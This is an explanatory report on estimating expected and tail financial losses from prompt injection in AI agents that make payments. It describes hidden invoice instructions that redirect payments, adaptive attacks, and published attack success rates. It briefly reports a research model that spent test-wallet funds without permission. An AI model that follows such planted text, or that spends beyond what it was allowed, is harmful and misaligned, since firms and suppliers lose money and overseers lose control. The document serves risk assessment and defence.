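# Expected and tail losses from prompt injection in AI agents that control money or accounts

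## How a hidden instruction turns into a financial loss

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in text or images that a language model will process, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The damage is mostly wrong answers or leaked information if the model can only write answers, but the attack can move money if the model can also pay invoices, place trades or change account details. Even if each planted instruction has very little chance of working, an agent that reads thousands of documents a year and can spend large sums may still cause a serious loss. Anyone who deploys or approves such an agent therefore needs an estimate of the loss in money as well as a test score.

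An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, for example to transfer money, ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model processes next. The cycle repeats until the task is complete.

*SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four levels of agent autonomy. An advisory agent makes recommendations and people act on them. A supervised agent executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. A delegated agent handles a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review from time to time. A fully autonomous agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation without people reviewing individual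 transactions. Poisoned text can do harm even at the advisory level, if a person acts on the bad advice. At the delegated and fully autonomous levels, it may cause a transfer that no person checks beforehand.

The attacks that matter most for such agents are indirect, meaning that the attacker leaves text where the agent will come across it instead of talking to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Researchers demonstrated the technique against Bing Chat in February 2023, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). By July 2026 the security firm Zscaler had found live web pages with hidden instructions for agents, as reported in Paganini's *Hidden Web Prompts Trick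 AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026). An agent's own unauthorised spending is a different problem and needs its own estimate. Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a research model paid fees from a test crypto wallet without permission after reasoning that the spending was acceptable.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

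Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes the input. David C argues that a language model has no such separation. Everything it processes, including the user's request and the supplier's invoice, arrives as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

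Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that label it as the user's request, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined why the labels fail. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, on the internal activations of several models. The training data was the same neutral web text wrapped in each label in turn, so a probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user's request but was labeled as tool output. The probes mostly classed it as user text, which means the wording outweighed the label. In one model the score for "user" was 87.6%, compared with 99.7% for user text under its correct label.

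Attacks succeeded more often where this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Neither figure transfers to a payment agent, since both depend on the models and attacks in that experiment. In a separate test in the same paper, plain injected commands succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time on all models but one. Ye and colleagues think models achieve such good results by memorising patterns, so they refuse attacks that resemble those in their training but can't reliably tell who is speaking. If that is right, further training will lower the success rate on familiar attacks but won't guarantee protection against new ones.

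### One invoice, from inbox to bank

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts-payable agent opens suppliers' invoices, matches them to purchase orders and schedules the payments. One invoice, for goods that did arrive, contains an instruction in white type on a white page to pay a different bank account from the one on file. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, describes nearly the same case and points out that employees cannot guarantee that they will check every invoice's details when there are many invoices. Several more things have to happen before the manufacturer loses money.

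A hidden instruction can cause a loss only if the agent reads it. A mail filter may reject the invoice, or a detector may cut the suspicious sentences out of it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, includes a banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a December bill and text inside the bill is meant to redirect the payment. A filter called PIGuard removed the stock wording of that injection before the agent could act on it. The benchmark also includes an adaptive attack, which pursues the same goal in different words, revised based on the agent's responses. When estimating losses, the count of attempts should include every poisoned invoice that reaches the filter if the success rate was measured with the filter on, but only those that get past it if the rate was measured with the filter off.

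After reading the hidden instruction, the agent may ignore it, flag it to a clerk, or follow it. Even if the agent follows it, the theft succeeds only if the agent calls the payment tool in a way that serves the attacker. It may instead enter the wrong account number or stop halfway. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates two ways an injection can misuse payment tools. In the first, the user asks for a transfer to savings, but the injected text makes the agent call a bill-paying function instead. In the second, the user wants to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false "correction" to the transaction record changes the total. The agent then calls the right tool and names the right recipient but sends the wrong amount. A list of approved payees could stop a payment to a stranger but would not stop the dinner payment.

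The payment then goes through checks outside the model, such as spending limits, approved-payee lists, a phone call to the supplier or a manager's signature. Whether these checks work depends on what they examine. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, notes that the protocol's cryptographically signed mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced the mandate. A formally valid transaction can still differ from what the user wanted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a procurement agent with needlessly broad access to financial systems. The attacker gets in through a compromised tool rather than an invoice, but the result is similar. The agent approves payments without triggering an alert,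 and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the payments.

Those clean logs can hinder the last step, recovery, by delaying discovery. The manufacturer may discover the diversion within the hour and get its bank to recall the transfer, or it may learn of the loss a month later from an unpaid supplier. Some payment systems don't allow recalls, and Mao and colleagues list irreversible transactions among the features that general research on language-model security tends to overlook.

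### The chain as a product

Each link has a probability that depends on the links before it, so the chain multiplies out. Writing *N* for the number of attempts a year (an attempt is one injected text read once by the agent), *S* for the average cost of a loss event, and the upright bar for "given that":

Expected annual loss = *N* × P(follows) × P(pays | follows) × P(passes checks | pays) × P(not recovered | passes) × *S*

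Suppose the manufacturer's agent meets 40 poisoned invoices a year (all figures here are invented). It follows the planted instruction in 2% of them, and 80% of those times it makes a working payment call. The checks let 25% of those payments through, and the firm fails to recover the money in 75% of those cases. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 0.3% chance of loss per attempt, or 0.12 loss events a year, roughly one every eight years. If a loss event costs $300,000 on average, the expected annual loss is $36,000. A firm that usually recovers part of the money should account for this by lowering *S*, the average loss per event, and not count it again in the recovery probability.

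A security test of this agent would report an attack success rate of 1.6% (2% times 80%), which does not account for the checks, the recovery or the sums at stake. A hypothetical competitor's agent might be ten times harder to fool, at 0.16%, but pay through a system with no checks and no recall. With the same average cost, the manufacturer would lose $900 per attempt and the competitor $480. The competitor's tenfold advantage in the test would be less than twofold in money, and would disappear if its average payment were somewhat larger.

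Each probability in the multiplication must be conditional on the earlier steps, and so must the cost, but the steps need not be independent. Suppose that payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval. Half of the agent's fraudulent payment calls are for $9,500, of which 90% pass, and half are for $200,000, of which 5% pass (these figures are also invented). Multiplying the average pass rate, 47.5%, by the average amount requested, $104,750, gives about $49,800 per call. The correct expected loss is $9,275 per call, the average of 90% of $9,500 and 5% of $200,000. The large requests rarely become losses, so the average cost of a loss event is about $19,500, far below the average request. Multiplying the averages overstates the loss here, but would understate it in a firm whose checks are weakest on its largest accounts.

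Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a shorter version of the product for automated systems in general:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

*F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *A* is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1, *S* is severity, and E stands for the average. If there is no loss without harm and no harm without a failure, the average loss per decision is the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of that harm. In the paper's stylised example of automated lending, 3% of decisions involve a failure, 85% of failures go through unchecked, and each harmful failure costs $50,000, so the average loss is $1,275 per decision. Adding human review cuts the 85% to 15% and the loss to $225, with the model unchanged.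 For prompt injection, P(F) corresponds to the attack success rate, the middle term to the checks and the chance of recovery, and E[S | H] to the average cost of a loss event.

The formula does not account for an attacker. It applies to a single decision, so the number of attempts has to come from another source. It also assumes that the level of automation does not affect the chance of failure. Srivastava and Sah concede that this assumption may not hold even for ordinary errors. It seems weaker still for attacks, because thieves have good reason to seek out and study agents that pay without asking for approval.

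The evidence for particular values is also thin. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* (2026) applies the same split to 203 finance incidents from a public database and finds harm 5.76 times as likely under high automation as under human supervision. The 95% interval runs from 1.53 to 8.37, the study used keywords to decide which incidents were highly automated, and public databases over-represent failures that made the news. The result is much better evidence that high automation makes harm more likely than of how much more likely. Srivastava and Sah's estimate that Knight Capital had a 98% chance of failure is also unreliable. The trading firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 through faulty software, and they set that loss equal to the expected loss to solve for the probability. But a single loss can't show how likely it was, because a failure with a 1% chance would have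 cost Knight the same amount when it happened.

### The average year and the worst one

Both versions of the product give an average, and when losses are rare, the average can be an amount that almost no year produces. The table breaks down the manufacturer's $36,000 average across 1,000 equally likely hypothetical versions of the coming year. Most loss events are single diverted invoices. The very expensive ones happen when the agent overwrites a large supplier's stored bank details, and every later payment goes to the thief until somebody notices.

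| Loss in the year (invented) | Years out of 1,000 | Total over those years |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 887 | $0 |
| $50,000 | 88 | $4.4 million |
| $240,000 | 15 | $3.6 million |
| $1.5 million | 8 | $12 million |
| $8 million | 2 | $16 million |

The expected annual loss is the average over all 1,000 years, which is $36 million divided by 1,000, or $36,000. This is the right figure for comparing the agent's savings with its losses over a long period or across many similar firms. It is a poor guide to the coming year, because the manufacturer loses nothing in 887 of the 1,000 years and never loses an amount close to $36,000.

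The 99% loss, called value at risk in finance, is the annual loss exceeded in one year out of a hundred. Ten of the 1,000 years have losses above $240,000, so the manufacturer's 99% loss is $240,000. This figure marks where the worst 1% of years begins but doesn't measure how large the losses in those years are. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those years. The worst ten years cost $28 million together, so the expected shortfall at the 1% level is $2.8 million, nearly eighty times the expected annual loss. Losses of this kind are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. Here, the worst ten years account for more than three quarters of the money lost over the 1,000 years.

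The three measures also respond differently when the worst losses are underestimated. Suppose the manufacturer's two worst years would cost $16 million each, instead of the $8 million it estimated. The expected annual loss rises to $52,000, which might still not draw attention in a budget meeting. Expected shortfall rises from $2.8 million to $4.4 million, and the 99% loss stays at $240,000.

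## Reading published attack success rates

The manufacturer's attack success rate of 1.6% was invented. A real firm would probably choose a rate from the many published test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports success rates for another model, Claude Mythos 5, including 0%, 0.45% and 29.7%. In the manufacturer's calculation, with everything else unchanged, these rates would give expected annual losses of $0, about $10,000 and about $670,000 respectively. Anthropic obtained them on different tasks, with different attackers, and with or without extra safeguards. A deployer has to know these conditions before using any of the rates.

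### What the percentage counts

An attack success rate can depend heavily on its denominator, as a public competition hosted by the security firm Gray Swan shows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. Gray Swan worked with government institutes and several AI developers to write 41 scenarios in which an agent did an ordinary job, such as sorting email, fixing code or handling bookings on a website. In each scenario, participants filled a gap in an email, file or web page with text meant to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%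 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are shares of attempts. Counted by scenario, the rate for Opus 4.5 is 35%, because at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Both figures come from the same 12,000 or so attempts, more than 300 per scenario. A scenario rate rises with the number of attempts each attacker gets, so it means little without that number. The loss formula multiplies by the number of attempts, so it needs the attempt rate. With 40 poisoned invoices a year and an attempt rate of 0.5%, the manufacturer would expect one successful attack every five years, but using the 35% scenario rate would wrongly give 14 a year.

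The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked for one on only 67,634 attempts. Dividing the successes by that number would give 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which suits a loss estimate better because a thief who emails an invoice containing a prompt injection can't withdraw it after seeing that the agent ignored it.

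### How hard the attackers tried

A fixed test set contains attacks written beforehand, and a model that resists them may still fall for new ones. Anthropic warns in the system card that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. It has also stopped reporting one older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but the adapted attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A near-zero rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

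Researchers use the word "adaptive" in two ways, so readers can't tell from the word alone what kind of attacker was tested. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers often call an attacker adaptive for knowing how the defence works, while security researchers reserve the word for one who keeps revising the attack. A thief who can send repeated invoices may be able to revise the attack in this way.

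In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The attempts succeeded 0.56% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But Shade had developed its attacks in those same scenarios against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then ran them on the new ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of the improvement may only be because the attacks weren't developed against Opus 5.

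### Why the competition's rates are called an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, meaning one reply and the tool calls the agent makes as part of it. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, the tools the agent had already used, and the exact tool call they had to cause, including its arguments. A real thief would have to discover or guess most of this. Gray Swan also asked the vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run in front of their models.

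For a payment agent, though, the published rate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its reply. If a manufacturer's agent pays the thief and mentions the new account number in its summary, the money has still been sent, though the firm is more likely to recover it. The rate for the harmful action alone was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly double its published rate, and between 1% and 3% for the most robust models. For Opus 4.5, the reply hid the harmful action in fewer than a quarter of the attacks that caused it, so the published rate of 0.5% becomes roughly 2% when only the action counts.

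The competition had other limits that may have lowered the rates. Each attack had to work within a single turn, whereas a real attacker might build up to the request over several emails. The total prize pool was $40,000, less than a single diverted invoice in the manufacturer's example. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have raised the rates, since one model that Dziemian and colleagues later tested both ways resisted attacks somewhat better with reasoning on. The net effect of these conditions is uncertain. A deployer shouldn't treat 0.5% as the highest attack success rate possible against a model like Opus 4.5, although "upper bound" is a fair description of what the attackers knew.

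### What the safeguards did

The same system card contains a test closer to a working product. Anthropic built 129 web environments that were not used in the model's training, and chose them so that the agent would always see the planted text. Professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) supplied the attacks, with ten attempts per environment. The agent ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser, and a program in each environment checked whether the attacker's goal had been met.

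Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded, in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Without extended reasoning, the rate was 4.30%, in 15 scenarios. When Anthropic repeated the test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, no attempts succeeded. Auto mode scans incoming content for injected instructions and separately blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

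The result that applies depends on what the deployer will run. Claude Cowork always has some protection, so 3.70% does not describe the product customers get. But auto mode comes with only some of Anthropic's products, and a firm that builds its own payment agent on Opus 5 can't assume it has an equivalent. Until that firm has tested its own safeguards, 3.70% is the more relevant figure. If a firm uses auto mode, the success rate already includes its effect, so the firm should not count it again in the later term for payments that pass the checks.

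The attempt rate and the scenario rate can also move in opposite directions when a safeguard is added. In the coding test, scanning incoming content lowered the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. With rates this low, chance is a likely explanation. Anthropic says the same about a similar rise in a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, where one extra success in 2,800 attempts moved the rate from 0.39% to 0.43%. A vendor could make the same safeguard look useful or useless by choosing which of the two rates to quote.

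### How far the tested tools resemble the deployer's

An attack success rate measured on one kind of work can be far off for another. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts when it wrote code, 0.82% when it worked a computer through the screen, and 29.7% when it used a browser. The attackers also differed, so the browser alone may not explain the gap. But a firm that chose Mythos 5 for its coding result and then gave it a browser and a company card would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of about 65.

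In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools directly, including tools for shopping and finance. The success rate was 4.82% of attempts for these agents, 3.13% for agents that worked through a screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. The tool-calling agents are the most similar to an invoice agent, which usually reads a document and calls a payment function. But the organisers simulated the tools with pre-written or model-generated responses, and they suspect that this made the attacks easier than in the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts.

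OpenAI's results fall in the same range. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI also published a rate of about 0.05% for Sol, but that covers direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text, so it is the wrong figure for an agent that reads suppliers' invoices. All these percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and, as TechRepublic notes, are not the probability of a breach in live use.

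*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, two models that OpenAI released in October 2026. If robustness means the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rates were 2.87% and 4.20%. Cross took the scores from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, so they are worth checking against the card itself.

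Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The harms include unintended financial transactions. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol, close to OpenAI's own average, and 0.2% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in this result, though it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with filters on.

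The benchmark also ranks OpenAI's three models in the opposite order from OpenAI's own tests. When the attacker had fifteen attempts, Sol resisted best and Luna worst. A difference of one percentage point between two models on one vendor's test is therefore a poor reason to choose between them. The gap between 0.2% and 3.1% is more informative because both figures come from the same attacks.

### What zero successes prove

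Auto mode's result in the browser test, no successes in 1,290 attempts, doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

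The 3 in the bound 3/*n* appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true success rate were higher than 3/*n*, more than 95% of tests of *n* independent attempts would record at least one success. With no successes in 1,290 independent attempts, the bound is 0.23%.

The attempts were probably far from independent. Without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. If each attempt had independently had a 3.7% chance of success, about 41 scenarios would have had at least one success. Some scenarios were evidently vulnerable and most were not, so ten attempts at one scenario provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. In the extreme case where repeated attempts add no information, the effective sample size is 129, and the bound is 2.3%.

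A rough calculation gives a bound of about 1%, between the two. If the 48 successes were spread evenly over the 11 scenarios, the variance between scenarios was about four times what independent attempts would produce, so the 1,290 attempts would contain about as much information as 300 independent ones. An uneven spread would raise the bound. The calculation also assumes that successes would cluster in the same way with auto mode on, which a test without successes cannot confirm. For a decision about money, 2.3% is the safer bound.

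### When the attack changes

Both versions of the bound also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Events in August 2026 showed how badly that assumption can fail. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change to the company's coding agent and cited as evidence a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios, which it had kept from Anthropic, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models running auto mode. The 3/*n* bound is 0.42% if the attempts were independent and 4.2% if only the scenarios count.

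In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack designed for Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that his main version worked in three of five runs, and that two forms of a second version worked in three and four of five runs, respectively. Rehberger cautioned that samples this small do not establish a general success rate.

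Five runs are still enough to rule out bad luck as the explanation. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and even 15% is more than three times the looser of the two bounds. The commissioned test may well have been accurate for the attacks it contained. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) argues that such a test measures resistance to attacks that somebody thought of in advance, whereas Rehberger designed his afterwards, with the defences in view. The bound accounts for chance in sampling from one pool of attacks, so it doesn't cover Rehberger's attack, which came from outside that pool.

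Another result in the same announcement should have made readers more cautious about the zero. Willison reports that Anthropic also tested auto mode on clearly dangerous commands that testers had slipped into coding sessions. It stopped 89% of them, so 11% would have got through. The two results are consistent because in the injection test, auto mode had a dangerous command to block only if the model first followed the hidden instruction, whereas in this test the command was already there. Auto mode's protection therefore depends partly on the model rarely being fooled, and an attack that reliably fools the model removes much of that protection.

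Data from the Gray Swan competition suggest that an attack that has worked once will often work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. Opus 4.5's 0.5% success rate includes the many failed attempts participants made while searching for a working attack, so an attacker who already has one is far more likely to succeed on the next attempt. A payment agent with a few fixed tools may be harder to trick than a coding agent that can run programs, but the competition included both kinds.

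### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

A vendor may respond to this worry by reporting that its model has resisted, or been trained on, many thousands of attacks. That number is less impressive if most of those attacks are the same attack in different words.

He and colleagues tested this with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write injections. Both tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training either copy. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The strongest method succeeded against it in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.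 The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used a different training method, a different model or both.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the two percentages amount to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had selected tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model. With so few tasks, the gap of eight could be partly chance. The comparison also concerns training, so it applies only indirectly to a test of a finished product.

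Separate evidence supports the researchers' explanation, though. They sorted the successful attacks by strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, and checked at intervals how well the strategies collected so far accounted for a set of attacks from elsewhere. If the tools had kept discovering relevant ideas, the match would have kept improving. For RL-Hammer it levelled off early, and for PISmith it stalled or declined after the first two intervals. Both tools had built-in incentives to vary their attacks, but these rewarded variety in wording, which RL-Hammer could achieve by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

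Human attackers also reuse their own attacks. Gray Swan removed only exact copies from its 272,000 attempts, so two attacks that differed by a comma both stayed in. Among the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 nearly identical texts by one participant, all telling the agent that it was inside a simulation. They report a success rate of 4.82% against tool-calling agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow is justified only if almost every attempt counts as independent evidence. If many attempts were rewordings of a few ideas, the true uncertainty is larger. Whether real thieves would use the same ideas is a further uncertainty that the interval doesn't cover.

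Reusing attack strategies affects the 3/*n* bound in the same way as running each scenario ten times. Suppose a vendor reports no successes in 6,000 attempts (an invented figure), but the attacks use only 30 distinct strategies. The bound is 0.05% if *n* is the number of attempts but 10% if it is the number of strategies, and even the 10% assumes that the 30 are a fair sample of the strategies attackers will use. A vendor should therefore be able to state how many different strategies its test included. Researchers have begun to publish such counts. *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces another automated attacker, lists 34 known techniques and reports successes with 31 of them. These counts are more useful than the number of attempts, but a list of known techniques can't cover those that haven't been discovered yet.

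### Choosing a low, central and high figure

No published rate comes from the deployer's own agent, so a single figure would imply too much certainty. Three figures, each set by a simple rule, reflect the uncertainty better. The starting point is the adaptive test whose tools most resemble the deployer's, if the testers checked whether the agent took the harmful action and the attempt rate is available.

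The low figure is the success rate per attempt in that test with safeguards on, provided the deployer will run the same safeguards. If the test recorded no successes, the low figure is 3 divided by the number of attempts, not zero.

The central figure also depends on the safeguards. A deployer that will run the tested safeguards can use the measured attempt rate or, if no attack succeeded, an upper bound of 3 divided by the number of scenarios. A deployer whose safeguards are different or untested should use the rate without safeguards for both the low and the central figure. In Anthropic's browser test, these rules give a central figure of 2.3% with auto mode and 3.7% without it. The upper bound is a reasonable central estimate because it allows only for chance within the test, and the Claude Code results suggest that new attacks cause more error than chance does.

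The high figure should allow for an attacker who has already found an attack that works. Rehberger's runs and the repeated attacks from the competition both suggest a success rate of 50% or more for such an attacker. The deployer should assume that some attempts are targeted, apply a 50% success rate to those, and keep the central rate for the rest, because most poisoned text is likely to be cruder.

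The table applies these rules to the manufacturer, assuming that its agent runs on Opus 5 with auto mode and that the browser test is the closest match. The 40 poisoned invoices, the checks, the recovery rate and the $300,000 average cost are the invented figures used earlier, and the assumption that one invoice in 40 is targeted is also invented.

| Estimate | Attack success rate | Expected annual loss |
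|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.23% for all 40 attempts | $5,200 |
| Central | 2.3% for all 40 attempts | $52,000 |
| High | 2.3% for 39 attempts, 50% for one | $79,000 |

The low and central estimates use the same test result, but the central one is ten times higher because they differ in whether *n* counts attempts or scenarios. In the high estimate, the single targeted invoice accounts for more than a third of the expected loss. If two invoices in 40 were targeted, the expected loss would rise to about $106,000.

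## What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A thief whose first poisoned invoice fails can send another. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker against one deployment, and a breach occurs when at least one attempt in a campaign succeeds. The expected number of successes grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so the formula for expected annual loss can multiply by *N*. The chance of a breach grows more slowly, so the probability of a year without thefts requires a separate calculation.

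### If every attempt had the same chance

The bound for tests without successes used the chance that independent attempts all fail. For *k* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and in every other case there is at least one success:

P(breach in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
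| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one breach in *k* attempts is close to *k* × *p* as long as that product is far below 1. Ten attempts at 0.1% give about 1%. When *k* reaches 1/*p*, the chance is about 63% for any small *p*.

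*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same formula for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model into something it should refuse. In its example, a 1% success rate becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, though each attempt is no more effective. The paper adds that the example may not describe attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. Both exceptions apply to payment agents.

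The attempts also have to differ from one another. A model that reads the same text with the same settings and no randomness will give the same answer each time, so 100 copies of one invoice count as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, includes an experiment that used one wording of each request for all 100 attempts and turned off the model's randomness. The responses varied only through side effects of how the server grouped its work. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A deployer who runs one poisoned invoice 200 times should check this ratio before putting 200 into the formula.

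### How the formula compares with test results

Anthropic reports success rates per attempt and per scenario, which can be used to test the formula if each scenario counts as a campaign. Its coding test provides 40 campaigns of 200 attempts each, and its computer-use test, which uses the same automated attacker, provides 14 more. For the Gray Swan benchmark, the system card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt and within fifteen.

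*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes an early test of repeated attempts by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, which ranged from emailing a stranger to running a harmful script. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

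The table compares the measured results with the formula. The Claude models after 3.5 Sonnet ran with extended reasoning and no added safeguards.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Breached, by the formula | Breached, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
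| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The formula overstates the chance of a breach in every row. Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, since "0.2%" covers anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but it can't explain the other gaps. If every attempt against Opus 4.8 had a 7.03% chance of success, 200 straight failures would occur in fewer than one in a million campaigns. The attacker had such a run in 17 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, the formula predicts breaches in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all 15 successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario.

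Scoring errors don't explain the gap either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that the programs or models that judge success make errors that add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly recorded a success in 0.1% of failed attempts (an invented figure), 18% of scenarios would appear breached after 200 attempts even if no attack worked. But random errors would spread across all scenarios, bringing the results closer to the formula.

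### Why the average rate misleads

The formula fails because success rates vary with the task, the tools and the kind of attack. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt against one of ten workflows and no chance against the other nine, so the average rate is 1%. If each workflow faces 100 attempts, applying the formula to that average gives a breach in 63% of them. The actual share is 10%, because the attacker will almost certainly breach the weak workflow and can't breach the others.

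The same thing happens in a milder form whenever rates are unequal. The attacker soon breaches the weak situations, so any new breaches must come from situations where success was always unlikely. If the rates differ at all, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the chance of a breach whenever there is more than one attempt.

If 15 attempts against a workflow have failed, that workflow is probably one of the more resistant ones, so the sixteenth attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was. Under the simple formula, both attempts would have the same chance of success.

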